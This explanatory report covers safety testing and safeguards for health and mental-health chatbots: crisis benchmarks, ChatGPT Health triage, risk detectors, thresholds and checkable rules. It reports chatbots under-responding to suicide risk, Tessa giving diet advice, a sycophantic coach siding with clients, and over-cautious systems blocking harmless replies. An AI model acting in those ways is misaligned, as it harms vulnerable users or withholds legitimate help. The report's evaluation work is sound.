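mPACT, which the Seattle company Mpathic released on 12 May 2026, has three benchmarks, on suicide risk, eating disorders and misinformation (mpathic, 2026). According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 50 licensed clinicians designed the suicide benchmark's 300 role plays, which run for 10 to 15 turns. Of the six models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest for safety and helpfulness together, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. All six did worse on eating disorders, where the signs of illness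 can look like discipline or an interest in fitness. GeekWire's summary is that the models generally avoid harm but fall short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a real crisis.

The leading labs pay Mpathic to improve their models' behaviour in such conversations, so the company has reason both to find problems it can help fix and to avoid embarrassing its clients. Its findings still agree with those of groups without this conflict. *MINDEVAL* (2025), another multi-turn benchmark, found that models did worse with patients whose depression or anxiety was severe. In Bentley and colleagues' ratings, too, chatbots noticed risk but then did too little about it.

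### Emergencies and crisis messages in ChatGPT Health

Physical symptoms raise a similar problem, since a chatbot may recognise a warning sign and still fail to tell the user to go to hospital. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 handles triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The team wrote 60 short cases and gave the service 16 versions of each, producing 960 answers. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms.

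In cases with one correct answer, the service recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%). This rate is easy to misread because all 64 answers were about just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such error in another 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. It seems to recognise textbook emergencies but to struggle when the danger depends on how a condition is developing. In the asthma case, it noted an early sign of failing breathing and then explained it away.

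The crisis banner was even less predictable. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, and a banner linking to the 988 crisis line appeared in only four. In one man's case, it appeared in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood results to the same text. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, even though having thought of a method makes a case more clinically severe.

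According to DHInsights, OpenAI objected that the service is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, not for single prompts. The objection is partly valid for triage, because the researchers also made the service choose one of four levels of urgency, and in a real conversation it might have asked how the patient's breathing had changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that real users describe their symptoms less clearly than these cases did. Neither side has shown which effect is larger. The objection does little to explain the banner results, since someone who discloses suicidal thoughts in a first message should not have to answer follow-up questions before seeing a crisis number.

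Later models may do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The cases and the product differed from those behind the earlier 52% figure, so the drop to 8% does not measure how much models have improved.

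### OpenAI's figures for its own model

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation produced the most favourable results. The company assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas and used an automated system to measure how often the model's replies followed its guidelines.

| Kind of conversation | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
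| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong and says that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm therefore doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad answer. The model in the August column complied in 77% of suicide cases but only 27% of those about psychosis and mania, so a good result on one condition is a poor guide to results on another.

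With more than 1,000 conversations in each set, the improvements are far too large to be chance. However, they do not show whether the model became safer or only better at the particular behaviour described in the guidelines OpenAI wrote, because OpenAI used those guidelines both to train the model and to test it. OpenAI also selected the conversations and ran the scoring.

Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so their ratings can't settle whether a reply is desirable. The 77% isn't directly comparable to the 0.77 that Bentley and colleagues report, which is corrected for chance agreement. If half of the replies were desirable, two people who guessed would agree 50% of the time, and the corrected score for OpenAI's clinicians would be only about 0.4 to 0.5.

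This limits how finely anyone can rank models. A rise from 77% to 91% under one fixed standard probably reflects a real change in behaviour, but a rise from 91% to 95% might not have appeared if a different panel of clinicians had written the standard.

OpenAI also reports that its latest models kept "over 95% reliability" in long conversations chosen because they were likely to fail. This is the most direct response so far to its own warning that safeguards may degrade, but the text does not define reliability. If 95% of conversations were free of failures, one in 20 contained a failure. If 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, about 64% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one failure.

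The chart covers conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. Refusing these requests is essential, but it is also what chatbots already do best. The woman who says her family "would manage better" without her does not ask for instructions, so a model could score 100% on this test without asking her whether she is thinking of suicide.

### How a good score can mislead

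Benchmarks become less useful over time. Morrin points out that once developers train a model on a fixed set of prompts, its score on them can rise without an equal gain in safety. When every model scores near the top, the benchmark also stops distinguishing between them. VERA-MH delays these problems by generating new conversations, but its 100 profiles are public and do not change. Belli and colleagues accept that a developer could tune a model to those profiles or publish only its best run. An operator that buys a model because of such a score should also test it on private profiles of its own.

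Simulated patients are only partly convincing. Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study found them mostly realistic as people with mental-health problems, but found their writing style less realistic and complained that they repeated themselves. The simulated patients also had trouble staying as guarded or open as instructed. The clinicians' ratings of how much a patient disclosed matched the assigned profile only 37% of the time, with errors in both directions. It is therefore uncertain how often the chatbots faced a patient who was holding back, which is the hardest case for them.

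Simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users were designed to draw bad replies from the chatbot, and Oxford warns against reading the results as the frequency of harm in ordinary use. A high failure rate in such a test shows that the model has a weakness, but not how many real users would encounter it.

The conversations are also short. Weilnhammer and colleagues stopped at 10 exchanges, or 20 turns, and Cheng and colleagues at 20 exchanges, or 40 turns. VERA-MH recommends a limit of 30 turns, and mPACT's role plays end by turn 15. The woman's remark about her family comes at her sixtieth turn, after all of these tests would have ended. Adam Raine's alleged exchanges with ChatGPT ran to thousands of messages. VERA-MH also treats each conversation as independent, so it cannot test how a chatbot uses memories of earlier ones.

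Longer tests are possible, but their cost rises faster than their length because the model processes the whole conversation again for each reply. With four times as many turns, it processes roughly 16 times as much text. At that rate, VERA-MH's cost would rise from $220 to about $3,500 for conversations of 120 turns, which is still little for a company with thousands of users at risk.

Finally, most of these tests send messages directly to the model through its API, the connection that other software uses. VERA-MH evaluates only the text of the replies and ignores pop-ups, timers and any human follow-up. A service's detector and staff might therefore catch most of the failures of a model that does poorly on the test. An operator's instructions to be warm may also make a model less safe than it was when tested without them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the faulty banner because they tested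 the product that users see. Operators need to do the same, with their own system prompt, detector and banners switched on.

### What a pass permits

Suppose a health chatbot has 200 test conversations with simulated users at risk, and the judge finds no serious failures. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 1.9% if the judge catches only 80% of failures. If the chatbot has 1,000 risky conversations a month, it could have up to about 19 serious failures a month, assuming real users behave like the simulated ones.

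A result like this is a reasonable basis for choosing the model over one that failed 20 of the 200 conversations, or for starting a limited release. The result applies only to the model version, language and condition tested. Cheng and colleagues found significantly more breaches in Chinese than in English, and VERA-MH's profiles are in English and mostly reflect people in the United States. The version of VERA-MH that Bentley and colleagues checked had no users under 18, so passing it would not justify opening a service to teenagers.

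A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a model encourages a simulated user to hide suicidal thoughts from her family, the operator knows the fault exists and can hold back the release. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark as a certificate or a replacement for human oversight, and the 19 possible failures a month are a good reason to take that warning literally. The operator can find out how many of them really happen only by examining its own users' conversations, as the Ash study did in addition to running benchmarks.

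## Adding a separate risk detector and setting its threshold

Even with a model that passed its tests, the invented service could have up to 19 serious failures a month. A separate risk detector gives the operator a second chance to notice danger. Suppose the chatbot misses the danger in 20% of risky conversations and the detector misses it in 10%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the danger in 2%, or 20 of the service's 1,000 risky conversations. If the detector misses only conversations that the chatbot also misses, both miss it in 10%, or 100 conversations.

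A separate detector will probably make errors in different cases from the chatbot. It only has to classify, so nobody needs to train it to be warm or agreeable. If it never reads the chatbot's replies, as with Ash's detector, even fifty turns of agreement from the chatbot can't influence it. But it also can't interpret answers that depend on the chatbot's questions, such as a "yes" when the chatbot asks a user whether she is thinking of suicide.

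The chatbot and the risk detector are likely to fail together when they are the same model or were trained on similar data. Both will also fail when the user writes nothing that reveals the risk.

### Training a detector on whole conversations

General-purpose detectors mostly look for sensitive topics, so they can confuse a suicide attempt ten years ago with a plan for tonight. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) at the health company Sword Health trained two small classifiers to tell these apart by judging each user message in light of the earlier conversation. Because real crises are rare, the team had a language model, GLM-4.6, play patients in about 300 scenarios they had written with clinical experts. GLM-4.6 also labelled the resulting 5,812 user messages.

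In the test, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of their messages, about 42 of which were unsafe. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe messages, the larger classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe ones. The figure was 6.6% for Meta's Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose detector with 8 billion parameters, and 8.4% for OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-safeguard 120B. But because there were only about 42 unsafe messages, the difference between catching 90% and 95% of them is about two messages.

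A false-alarm rate of 3.1% per message means that longer conversations are more likely to contain a false alarm. The test conversations averaged 17 user messages. If false alarms were independent, 41% of safe conversations of that length would contain at least one. The share would rise to 61% for conversations with 30 user messages, the number sent by the woman in the earlier example. Real false alarms cluster, so the true shares would be lower, but an operator comparing detectors still needs to know whether a quoted specificity is per message or per conversation.

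The team also tested using a flag to trigger an instruction to the chatbot. Simulated patients first described ordinary stress and later a crisis. With GLM-4.6 as the chatbot, the smaller classifier cut the share of conversations without an immediate safety response from 25.1% to 7.6%. But GLM-4.6 had also labelled the training data and judged the results, so both the classifier and the evaluation could have missed a kind of danger that GLM-4.6 overlooks.

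Reading earlier turns has limits too. Farinhas and colleagues trained the classifiers on at most 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, or roughly 3,000 English words. An hour of conversation can easily exceed that, so an operator should test how its detector handles longer conversations.

Detectors can also do much worse on text unlike their training data. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren studied a self-harm detector trained on human writing and found that such detectors produce so many false refusals on machine-written text that they are almost unusable. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* gives a milder example. Its detector scored 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, on 1,200 synthetic examples, but its sensitivity was about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and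 coded messages, the kind an operator most needs help with.

### Sword Health's three-part design

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, a July 2026 paper by Sword Health researchers, builds on MindGuard. A small classifier again reads each message along with the earlier turns. The team tuned it to miss as few risks as possible and accepted many false alarms, because a flag at this stage doesn't change what the user sees.

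A flagged message goes to a "pass-gate", a larger model (GPT-5-chat) that compares it with a written clinical policy. The pass-gate dismisses figures of speech, academic discussion and memories of past events without signs of current risk. For hopeless or ambiguous remarks, such as the woman's comment about her family, the policy calls for a clarifying question before any escalation.

The pass-gate can remove flags but can't add any, so it can only lower sensitivity. In two tests on single messages, sensitivity fell by about one percentage point. The benefit varied much more. On short prompts from a public NVIDIA dataset, the pass-gate cut the share of safe messages wrongly flagged from 10% to 1.6%. On Reddit posts from Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues' *CRADLE Bench*, a clinician-labelled benchmark covering seven kinds of crisis, the share fell only from 7.5% to 5.9%, a difference that could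 be due to chance. The Reddit posts are probably closer to what a distressed user would write.

If the pass-gate confirms the risk, the software inserts a protocol into the chatbot's instructions just before it replies. Under the self-harm protocol, the chatbot should acknowledge the disclosure, state the safety concern openly, encourage contact with a crisis service if danger is imminent, and then stay in the conversation. The protocol remains in place while the risk continues, so the chatbot doesn't have to rely on a system prompt it received sixty turns earlier.

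GPT-5-chat was both the pass-gate and one of the two chatbots in the study, so the chatbot and its check could make the same mistake. If GPT-5-chat mistakes an indirect remark for a figure of speech when chatting, it may do the same when checking and cancel a correct flag from the classifier. An operator can reduce this risk by using a chatbot and a checking model from different developers.

### What the psychologists found

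The team turned narratives from CRADLE Bench into 200 simulated patients, who had a total of 662 conversations with GPT-5-chat and the open model Qwen3.5-27B, with and without the safety layer. Five outside psychologists labelled the risky messages and rated the chatbots' responses without knowing whether the layer was on.

| Response to risk | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with layer | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Qwen3.5-27B with layer |
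|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too little | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| None | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Too much | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |

These estimates come from a statistical model that allows for differences between raters, and they are imprecise. GPT-5-chat's gain of 25.6 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50. Even so, both models clearly improved with the protocol. Working alone, they rarely ignored danger but mostly did too little about it, like the chatbots in Bentley and colleagues' study, and the protocol corrected this.

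The two chatbots started almost 35 points apart and finished within one point of each other, which suggests that the protocol accounted for much of the improvement. Putting the protocol permanently in the system prompt, with no detector, might therefore work nearly as well. The study didn't test this. It cites other research in which more than a third of a prompted chatbot's replies to suicide risk were still inappropriate, but that was a different system. An operator could compare the protocol with and without a detector before paying for one.

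The team measured detection on the 400 conversations with the layer on. Sensitivity was 0.92 and specificity 0.85, counting a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist had flagged a message in it. For individual messages, sensitivity was only 0.57. The detector did better on whole conversations because most people in danger sent several messages that it could flag. Someone who mentions suicide once and then changes the subject sends only one, so the lower figure may better indicate how likely the detector is to catch it. When the detector caught a risky conversation, it typically did so on the same turn as the first psychologist, but the average delay was 1.9 turns.

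The authors report no loss of performance in longer conversations. However, the longest group, which began at 19 turns, contained only 47 conversations, too few to rule out a substantial decline. The authors also excluded any conversation that reached 50 turns, so the result can't be extended to the woman's sixtieth turn.

All but one of the authors work for Sword Health, which sponsored the study, and the other has received an advisory fee from the company. Outside psychologists rated the responses without knowing which version they were rating, which reduces the scope for bias in the ratings but not in the choice of patients, protocol and comparison. The study also used simulated patients, which is another reason to treat the figures as provisional until someone repeats it with real conversations.

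### Warn, block, reroute or reshape

A detector's usefulness depends on what happens after it flags a conversation. The mildest response is a warning banner beside the chat. Anthropic shows its banner even for fictional scenarios about suicide, and its written protocol extends the banner to users who want to help somebody else. The resources can include Anthropic's digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through suicidal moments. A broad trigger makes sense because an unnecessary banner barely inconveniences a novelist. But a banner doesn't change the chatbot's reply, so a user could see a helpline number alongside a harmful answer.

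Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude brought up crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and held firm when they pushed back. That result covers the model and its banner together, so an operator can't use it to determine what either would achieve alone.

Blocking a chatbot's reply prevents a harmful answer. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) describes a design that replaces ordinary replies with a fixed safety script when the risk level is moderate or high. A fixed script avoids drift and flattery, but it can't respond to what the user just said. The design's example of moderate risk is "I feel I may lose control", which could describe a panic attack, and a fixed script is a poor answer to that. SonderMind (2026), a mental-health company, blocks replies only in high-risk situations. For disclosures without an active crisis, it shows resources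 and lets the conversation continue.

Rerouting sends the conversation to another model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and OpenAI says they followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. The user gets a real reply without an interruption, but the new model continues the same conversation, including any bad replies in it. If both models come from the same developer, they may also share some weaknesses.

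Sword's protocol and EmoGuard, the safeguard in *EmoAgent* (2025), reshape the chatbot's answer instead. EmoGuard monitors the user's emotions and distorted thinking, then advises the chatbot on how to continue. Reshaping keeps the conversation going and can correct the most common failure, which is doing too little. But the chatbot may not follow the advice, so the operator should have a fallback.

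An operator can catch a bad reply to a harmless message only by checking the reply itself. *DialogGuard* (Luo and Laban, 2025) compared several ways of using LLM judges to score replies for problems such as manipulation and psychological harm. Having a second judge correct the first, or taking a majority vote, gave the best balance. Having judges debate caught more problems but flagged too many borderline replies. Checking replies before the user sees them would add a delay, and extra judges would make it longer, so an operator might use the slower methods only in conversations that have already been flagged.

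### Setting the threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, and the operator chooses how high the score must be to flag a conversation. Lowering this threshold catches more risky conversations but also raises more false alarms. The table applies two pairs of error rates to the invented service, which has 1,000 risky and 99,000 safe conversations a month.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | Missed | False flags | Positive predictive value |
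|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.92 | 0.85 | 920 | 80 | 14,850 | about 6% |
| 1.00 | 0.9916 | 1,000 | 0 | about 830 | about 55% |

The upper row uses the Sword Health results and the lower row uses a different test set, so the table doesn't show which detector is better. Any detector would score well on a test made up of blatant danger and cheerful small talk. A perfect sensitivity score is also less certain than it looks. A detector that catches all of 100 risky test conversations could still have a true sensitivity of 97%, which would mean 30 missed conversations a month at this service.

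Most of the 14,850 false flags come from applying a false-positive rate measured on difficult conversations to ordinary traffic. Many of the safe conversations in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* involved people with symptoms of depression or anxiety, while many of the invented service's users have sore throats. If a fifth of the service's safe conversations were as difficult as Sword's, and the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest, there would be about 3,050 false flags and the positive predictive value would be 23%.

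The false-alarm rate also depends on the type of risk. In Sword's test, the detector never wrongly labelled a whole conversation as self-harm, and all the false alarms in safe conversations were about harm to others. A service that acted only on self-harm flags might therefore have a false-alarm rate far below 6%, though it shouldn't expect zero. On the study's overall mix, about 227 of the 400 conversations would have involved no self-harm risk, and no errors in 227 is compatible with an actual rate of up to 1.3%. At that upper limit, the service would get about 1,300 false flags a month, alongside 910 true ones.

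The share of risky conversations affects the result just as much. In Sword's test, three-quarters of conversations were risky and 92% of flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 6% of flags would be correct at the invented service. ChatGPT is a more extreme case. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* cites roughly 1.2 million weekly users with a suicide plan or intent. If they are 0.15% of all weekly users, even a specificity of 0.9916 per user would produce about 6.7 million false flags a week.

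Operators therefore need to set the threshold using a clinician-labelled sample of their own conversations, and set it again when the detector or the mix of users changes.

### A missed case against a needless interruption

A low threshold makes the detector less likely to miss a suicidal user, who could die, but it also causes more needless escalation. Farinhas and colleagues argue that this does harm too, because it can disrupt support and make people less willing to disclose. Someone who says she feels hopeless and is blocked may not say so again, so the detector would have nothing to flag. False flags also take up staff time. At five minutes each, 14,850 false flags a month take about 1,240 hours.

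The trade-off can be written down. Let *p* be the chance that a conversation is truly risky, *M* the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and *I* the harm that acting would do if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*I*, or in other words when

*p* > *I* / (*I* + *M*).

If acting prevents 50 times as much harm in a risky conversation as it causes in a safe one, the operator should act whenever the chance that a conversation is risky exceeds about 2%. If the ratio is 5 to 1, the threshold is about 17%.

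*M* is smaller than the full harm of a suicide because it includes only the harm that the action would prevent. If hardly anyone clicks on a banner, the banner's *M* is small even when the danger is extreme.

The same reasoning applies to changing the threshold. Raising the share of unsafe messages that the larger MindGuard classifier catches from 90% to 95% also raises its false-alarm rate from 3.1% to 5.4%. If 1% of 100,000 messages are unsafe, this change would catch 50 more of them and add about 2,280 false flags, or 46 for each extra catch. That tradeoff is easy to accept if a flag only displays a banner, since one more suicidal person would see a crisis number, but it is harder to accept if a flag blocks the conversation and indefensible if it leads to a police visit.

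A service should set a different threshold for each response. It can show a banner at a low score, insert a protocol at a higher one, and reserve blocking or an alert for the strongest evidence. At a positive predictive value of 6%, about 16 users who are not at risk see the banner for every one who is, which is tolerable if the banner is tactful and the chat continues.

Nobody has good numbers for *I*. Sword's psychologists found that the safety layer did little damage to rapport and slightly improved it with Qwen3.5-27B. But they rated rapport only in conversations where they had found risk, so their ratings don't show how users react to a safety response they didn't need. An operator could estimate this by comparing how often people leave or stop confiding after a false flag with how often similar users do so when the detector doesn't flag them.

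## Adapting and restricting the system for its users

Both false alarms and ordinary answers can harm some users more than others. Advice to eat a little less and weigh oneself once a week would help many people who ask a health chatbot about their weight, but it can make an eating disorder worse. Operators therefore have to adapt the system to its users, and sometimes restrict who may use it, for how long and in which version.

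### An eating-disorder chatbot that gave diet advice

In February 2022, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, put a chatbot called Tessa on its website. Tessa followed a script meant to help prevent eating disorders. NEDA also ran a helpline with human staff. Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, use press reports to reconstruct what happened next. On 31 March 2023, four days after the helpline staff's union was officially certified, NEDA told the staff that it would close the helpline and move its services to Tessa around 1 June. It denied that the union was the reason. On 29 May, the activist Sharon Maxwell posted evidence that Tessa recommended a calorie deficit, weekly weigh-ins and other weight-loss measures. NEDA suspended the chatbot the next day and, because the helpline was closing too, directed people to outside crisis services.

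It is uncertain how a scripted chatbot came to give this advice. NEDA described the responses as unprogrammed. Reddy and Reddy suspect that someone changed the content, or that a vendor updated the software, without a thorough review. They add that Tessa had no final check for diet advice in its answers and did not refer users who showed signs of illness to a human.

NEDA was also about to make Tessa, a prevention tool for people worried about their bodies, the first point of contact for people who might already be ill. An unchanged script can suit the first group and fail the second, so an operator should repeat its safety tests when the users change as well as when the software does.

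A service only for people with eating disorders can forbid weight-loss advice. Reddy and Reddy propose doing this with a word filter and a model that judges its own draft, and they report that the combination stopped every unsafe request in synthetic tests. A general health service can't ban such advice, because some of its users have good medical reasons to lose weight. It has to work out from the conversation who might have an eating disorder, which a filter for dieting words can't do.

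### A written role

An operator can write into the system prompt what the chatbot is for and which topics it must hand over. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe how Grow Therapy, a US company with a network of more than 25,000 clinicians, did this. Its clients have had over 350,000 conversations with a chatbot between therapy sessions.

Psychologists wrote instructions for the chatbot to act as a coach. It may help a client reflect or practise skills, but it must not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide someone through trauma or manage a crisis. When one of these comes up, it refers the client to their therapist and can offer a link for sending a message. The model can also retrieve extra guidance on subjects such as relationships or substance use, so the standing instructions don't have to cover everything.

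Grow uses simulated clients to test whether the coach keeps to its role. One of them asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking more of a medicine than the doctor prescribed. The coach has to notice that a routine conversation about anxiety has become one about medication.

A handover also needs someone to receive it. Grow's clients have a therapist, but many of the invented service's users have no clinician, so telling them to "ask your provider" would not help them. For each topic on its list, the operator should name an alternative, such as a pharmacist for questions about doses, and check that users can reach it.

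### Rules that software can check

A written role is only an instruction, and the model may not follow it. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki et al., October 2026) describes a stricter method, in which software applies four rules to each of the chatbot's replies. The team drafted the rules from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised them.

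| Rule | When the software acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis contact | The user shows a sign of crisis, or the subject is self-harm, and the reply lacks a recognised crisis number | Replaces the reply with a message that gives crisis contacts |
| Referral | Severity is at least moderate and the reply doesn't suggest a licensed professional | Adds a line that does |
| Medication | The reply names a medicine and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | Replaces the reply |
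| No reinforcement | The subject is self-harm or disordered eating and the reply gives a numerical target or approves of the behaviour | Replaces the reply |

The last rule would catch advice like Tessa's if the system recognised the user's eating disorder. But the rule is cruder than a clinician's judgement, because it also prohibits replies that quote a calorie target to say it is too low.

To apply the rules, a language model first answers fifteen factual questions about the exchange, such as whether the reply names a medicine. Software determines a sixteenth fact by searching the reply for 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers. The same facts always produce the same verdict, and the team checked the rules for consistency across all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. That check can't show whether the facts are right, and the language model may misread the exchange and get some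 of its fifteen answers wrong.

The team compared this system with an LLM judge, the same Llama 3.3 70B model given the same rules but deciding in one step. The two reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations. Of the 65 replies that already had a crisis contact, the judge marked 55 as needing one. When the researchers asked the model only whether those 55 replies contained a contact, it correctly identified one in 54. The rule-based system can't make this mistake because it searches each reply for the contacts' phone numbers.

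The judge did better at avoiding false alarms. Of the 81 replies that clinicians labelled as not breaking the crisis-contact rule, the rule-based system wrongly flagged 39 and the judge 23. Each missed 2 of the 13 replies that clinicians labelled as breaking it. In 50 conversations that the team had selected as harmless, the rule-based system blocked 22 replies and the judge blocked 4.

Most of this caution comes from a default setting that treats any unknown fact as dangerous. The team revised the rules to reflect the clinicians' decisions, which included adding NSSI as a trigger and narrowing the definition of acute distress. After the revision, the share of blocked replies on 500 borderline health questions rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. The new rules explained little of this increase. The team had also reworded the questions to the model, which now left acute distress undetermined in 56 cases,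 and the default setting blocked the reply in all of them.

Treating unknown facts as harmless would have cut the blocked replies from 80 to 24, but nobody knows how many real crises that would miss. Sending every conversation with an unknown fact to a person would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500. The clinicians saw these trade-offs and kept the cautious default, although Lyu and colleagues have no evidence that it catches crises the alternatives would miss.

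The system left only 56 of the 500 replies unchanged, and its authors say it is not ready for deployment. Each check took about 14 seconds, compared with 4 for the judge. The system also reads only a single exchange, so it would assess the woman's remark about her family without the hour of conversation before it. Its advantage is that the team could trace the extra blocking to one reworded question, which is much harder with a judge that gives only a verdict. An operator could get some of this benefit now by using exact rules only for facts that software can establish reliably, such as whether a reply contains a crisis number.

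### Local contacts, language and culture

Even that simple rule doesn't suit every country. A reply that gave a British user the US number 988 would pass the crisis-contact rule, while one that gave her the number of Samaritans, a UK helpline, would break it. Chatbots often make this mistake even without such a rule. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which mental-health apps frequently failed to give the right emergency contacts for the user's region unless the user prompted them further.

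An operator needs a tested list of contacts for each country it serves and a way to tell which country the user is in. An IP address can point to the wrong country if the user is travelling, so the chatbot should ask when it is unsure. Many services have users far from their home market. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), 55% of downloads of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, come from developing economies, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

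Translating the system is harder than replacing phone numbers because the clinicians' definition of acute distress depends on English phrasing, such as "always", "never" and statements with "can't". Under this definition, "I can't take it anymore" is a sign of crisis if the user is talking about life, but not if the user is talking about a breakup. Clinicians who work in another language would have to decide which phrases in that language indicate the same distress. Lyu and colleagues recommend that these clinicians also revise the rules, check the translated questions against their own labels and reconsider the cautious default. Nobody has yet tested the system in another language or country.

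Advice can also fail for cultural reasons, even when the translation is perfect. Telling a teenager to confide in a parent is sound advice for many, but it could endanger one whose family would punish them for what they disclosed. The chatbot can reduce this risk by asking whom the user trusts before suggesting anyone to confide in.

### How much the model should remember

The model needs some of a user's history to adapt to that user. OpenAI and Grow Therapy made opposite changes to how much history their models receive, and both report that their change helped.

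In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about warning signs in earlier chats that ChatGPT can use in later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

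OpenAI gives no starting rates. Because the new rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier rate of safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases was at most 72% if the 39% gain is relative, or at most 61% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the model fell short in more than a quarter of these cases before the change, although OpenAI designed the cases to be difficult.

Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. An average can't show how serious the errors were. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that most notes had a trivial error, or that about one in six was completely wrong and the rest were perfect. The difference matters because an error in a note outlasts the chat that produced it. If a note wrongly records that a novelist plans to kill herself, ChatGPT may treat her next few questions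 about the novel's plot as warning signs.

Grow reduced how much of the earlier conversation its AI coach received, to make the coach less sycophantic. Grow's clinical reviewers had noticed that the coach kept siding with clients in conflicts with other people and did little to help them examine their own part. Scult and colleagues traced this partly to the model's memory. Over many turns, the client's version of events accumulated in the text the model worked from, and the model increasingly adopted the client's emotional stance. The paper reports a measurable improvement in the coach's sycophancy score but gives no figure, and three of its five authors work for Grow.

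The two changes are compatible because they concern different information and different failures. OpenAI's model lacked a fact, such as a suicidal remark in last week's chat, which a two-line note can supply. Grow's model had a long transcript of a client complaining about other people, in the client's own words, and of its own sympathetic replies, which served as examples for the next one. Shortening the transcript reduces its influence on the next reply, and a short note about a past risk adds very little of that influence back.

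Each method also has a danger that the other can reduce. A shorter memory may drop an important message. If the model received only the last twenty turns, it could get the woman's remark about her family without her earlier message that she had lost her job. An operator can shorten the transcript, add a note of the risk, and run a separate detector on the whole conversation. The note should record what the user said and when, for example "said her family would manage better without her; has not mentioned a plan". A note that her family doesn't support her would reintroduce her view as fact.

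The best transcript length probably differs between services. To find it, an operator could run the same simulated conversations with the full transcript, a shortened one, and a shortened one with a note. It could then score each version for both sycophancy and missed danger, since scoring sycophancy alone would favour the shortest transcript.

### Panic that looked like a crisis

Grow's reviewers also found that its safety system was unnecessarily sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. These false alarms were disruptive because, at the highest level of concern, Grow's software pauses the conversation and alerts the therapist. The company adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues say that false alarms fell and that the system still detected genuine concerns, but again they give no numbers.

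The second claim needs a lot of evidence. Even if the new thresholds caught all 50 genuine crises in a test, they could still miss up to about 6% of genuine crises in use. An operator that changes the thresholds should test them on as many real crises as it can find, including some in which the person was also panicking.

A tight chest and shortness of breath can be signs of a panic attack or severe asthma, the condition that ChatGPT Health most often underestimated in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues. An operator that makes its suicide detector less sensitive to these symptoms should therefore keep a separate check for medical emergencies, as Grow does.

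### Keeping minors out

An operator may decide that adapting the system isn't enough and that some people shouldn't use it at all. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours a day and then reduce the limit, while it introduced a system to estimate users' ages.

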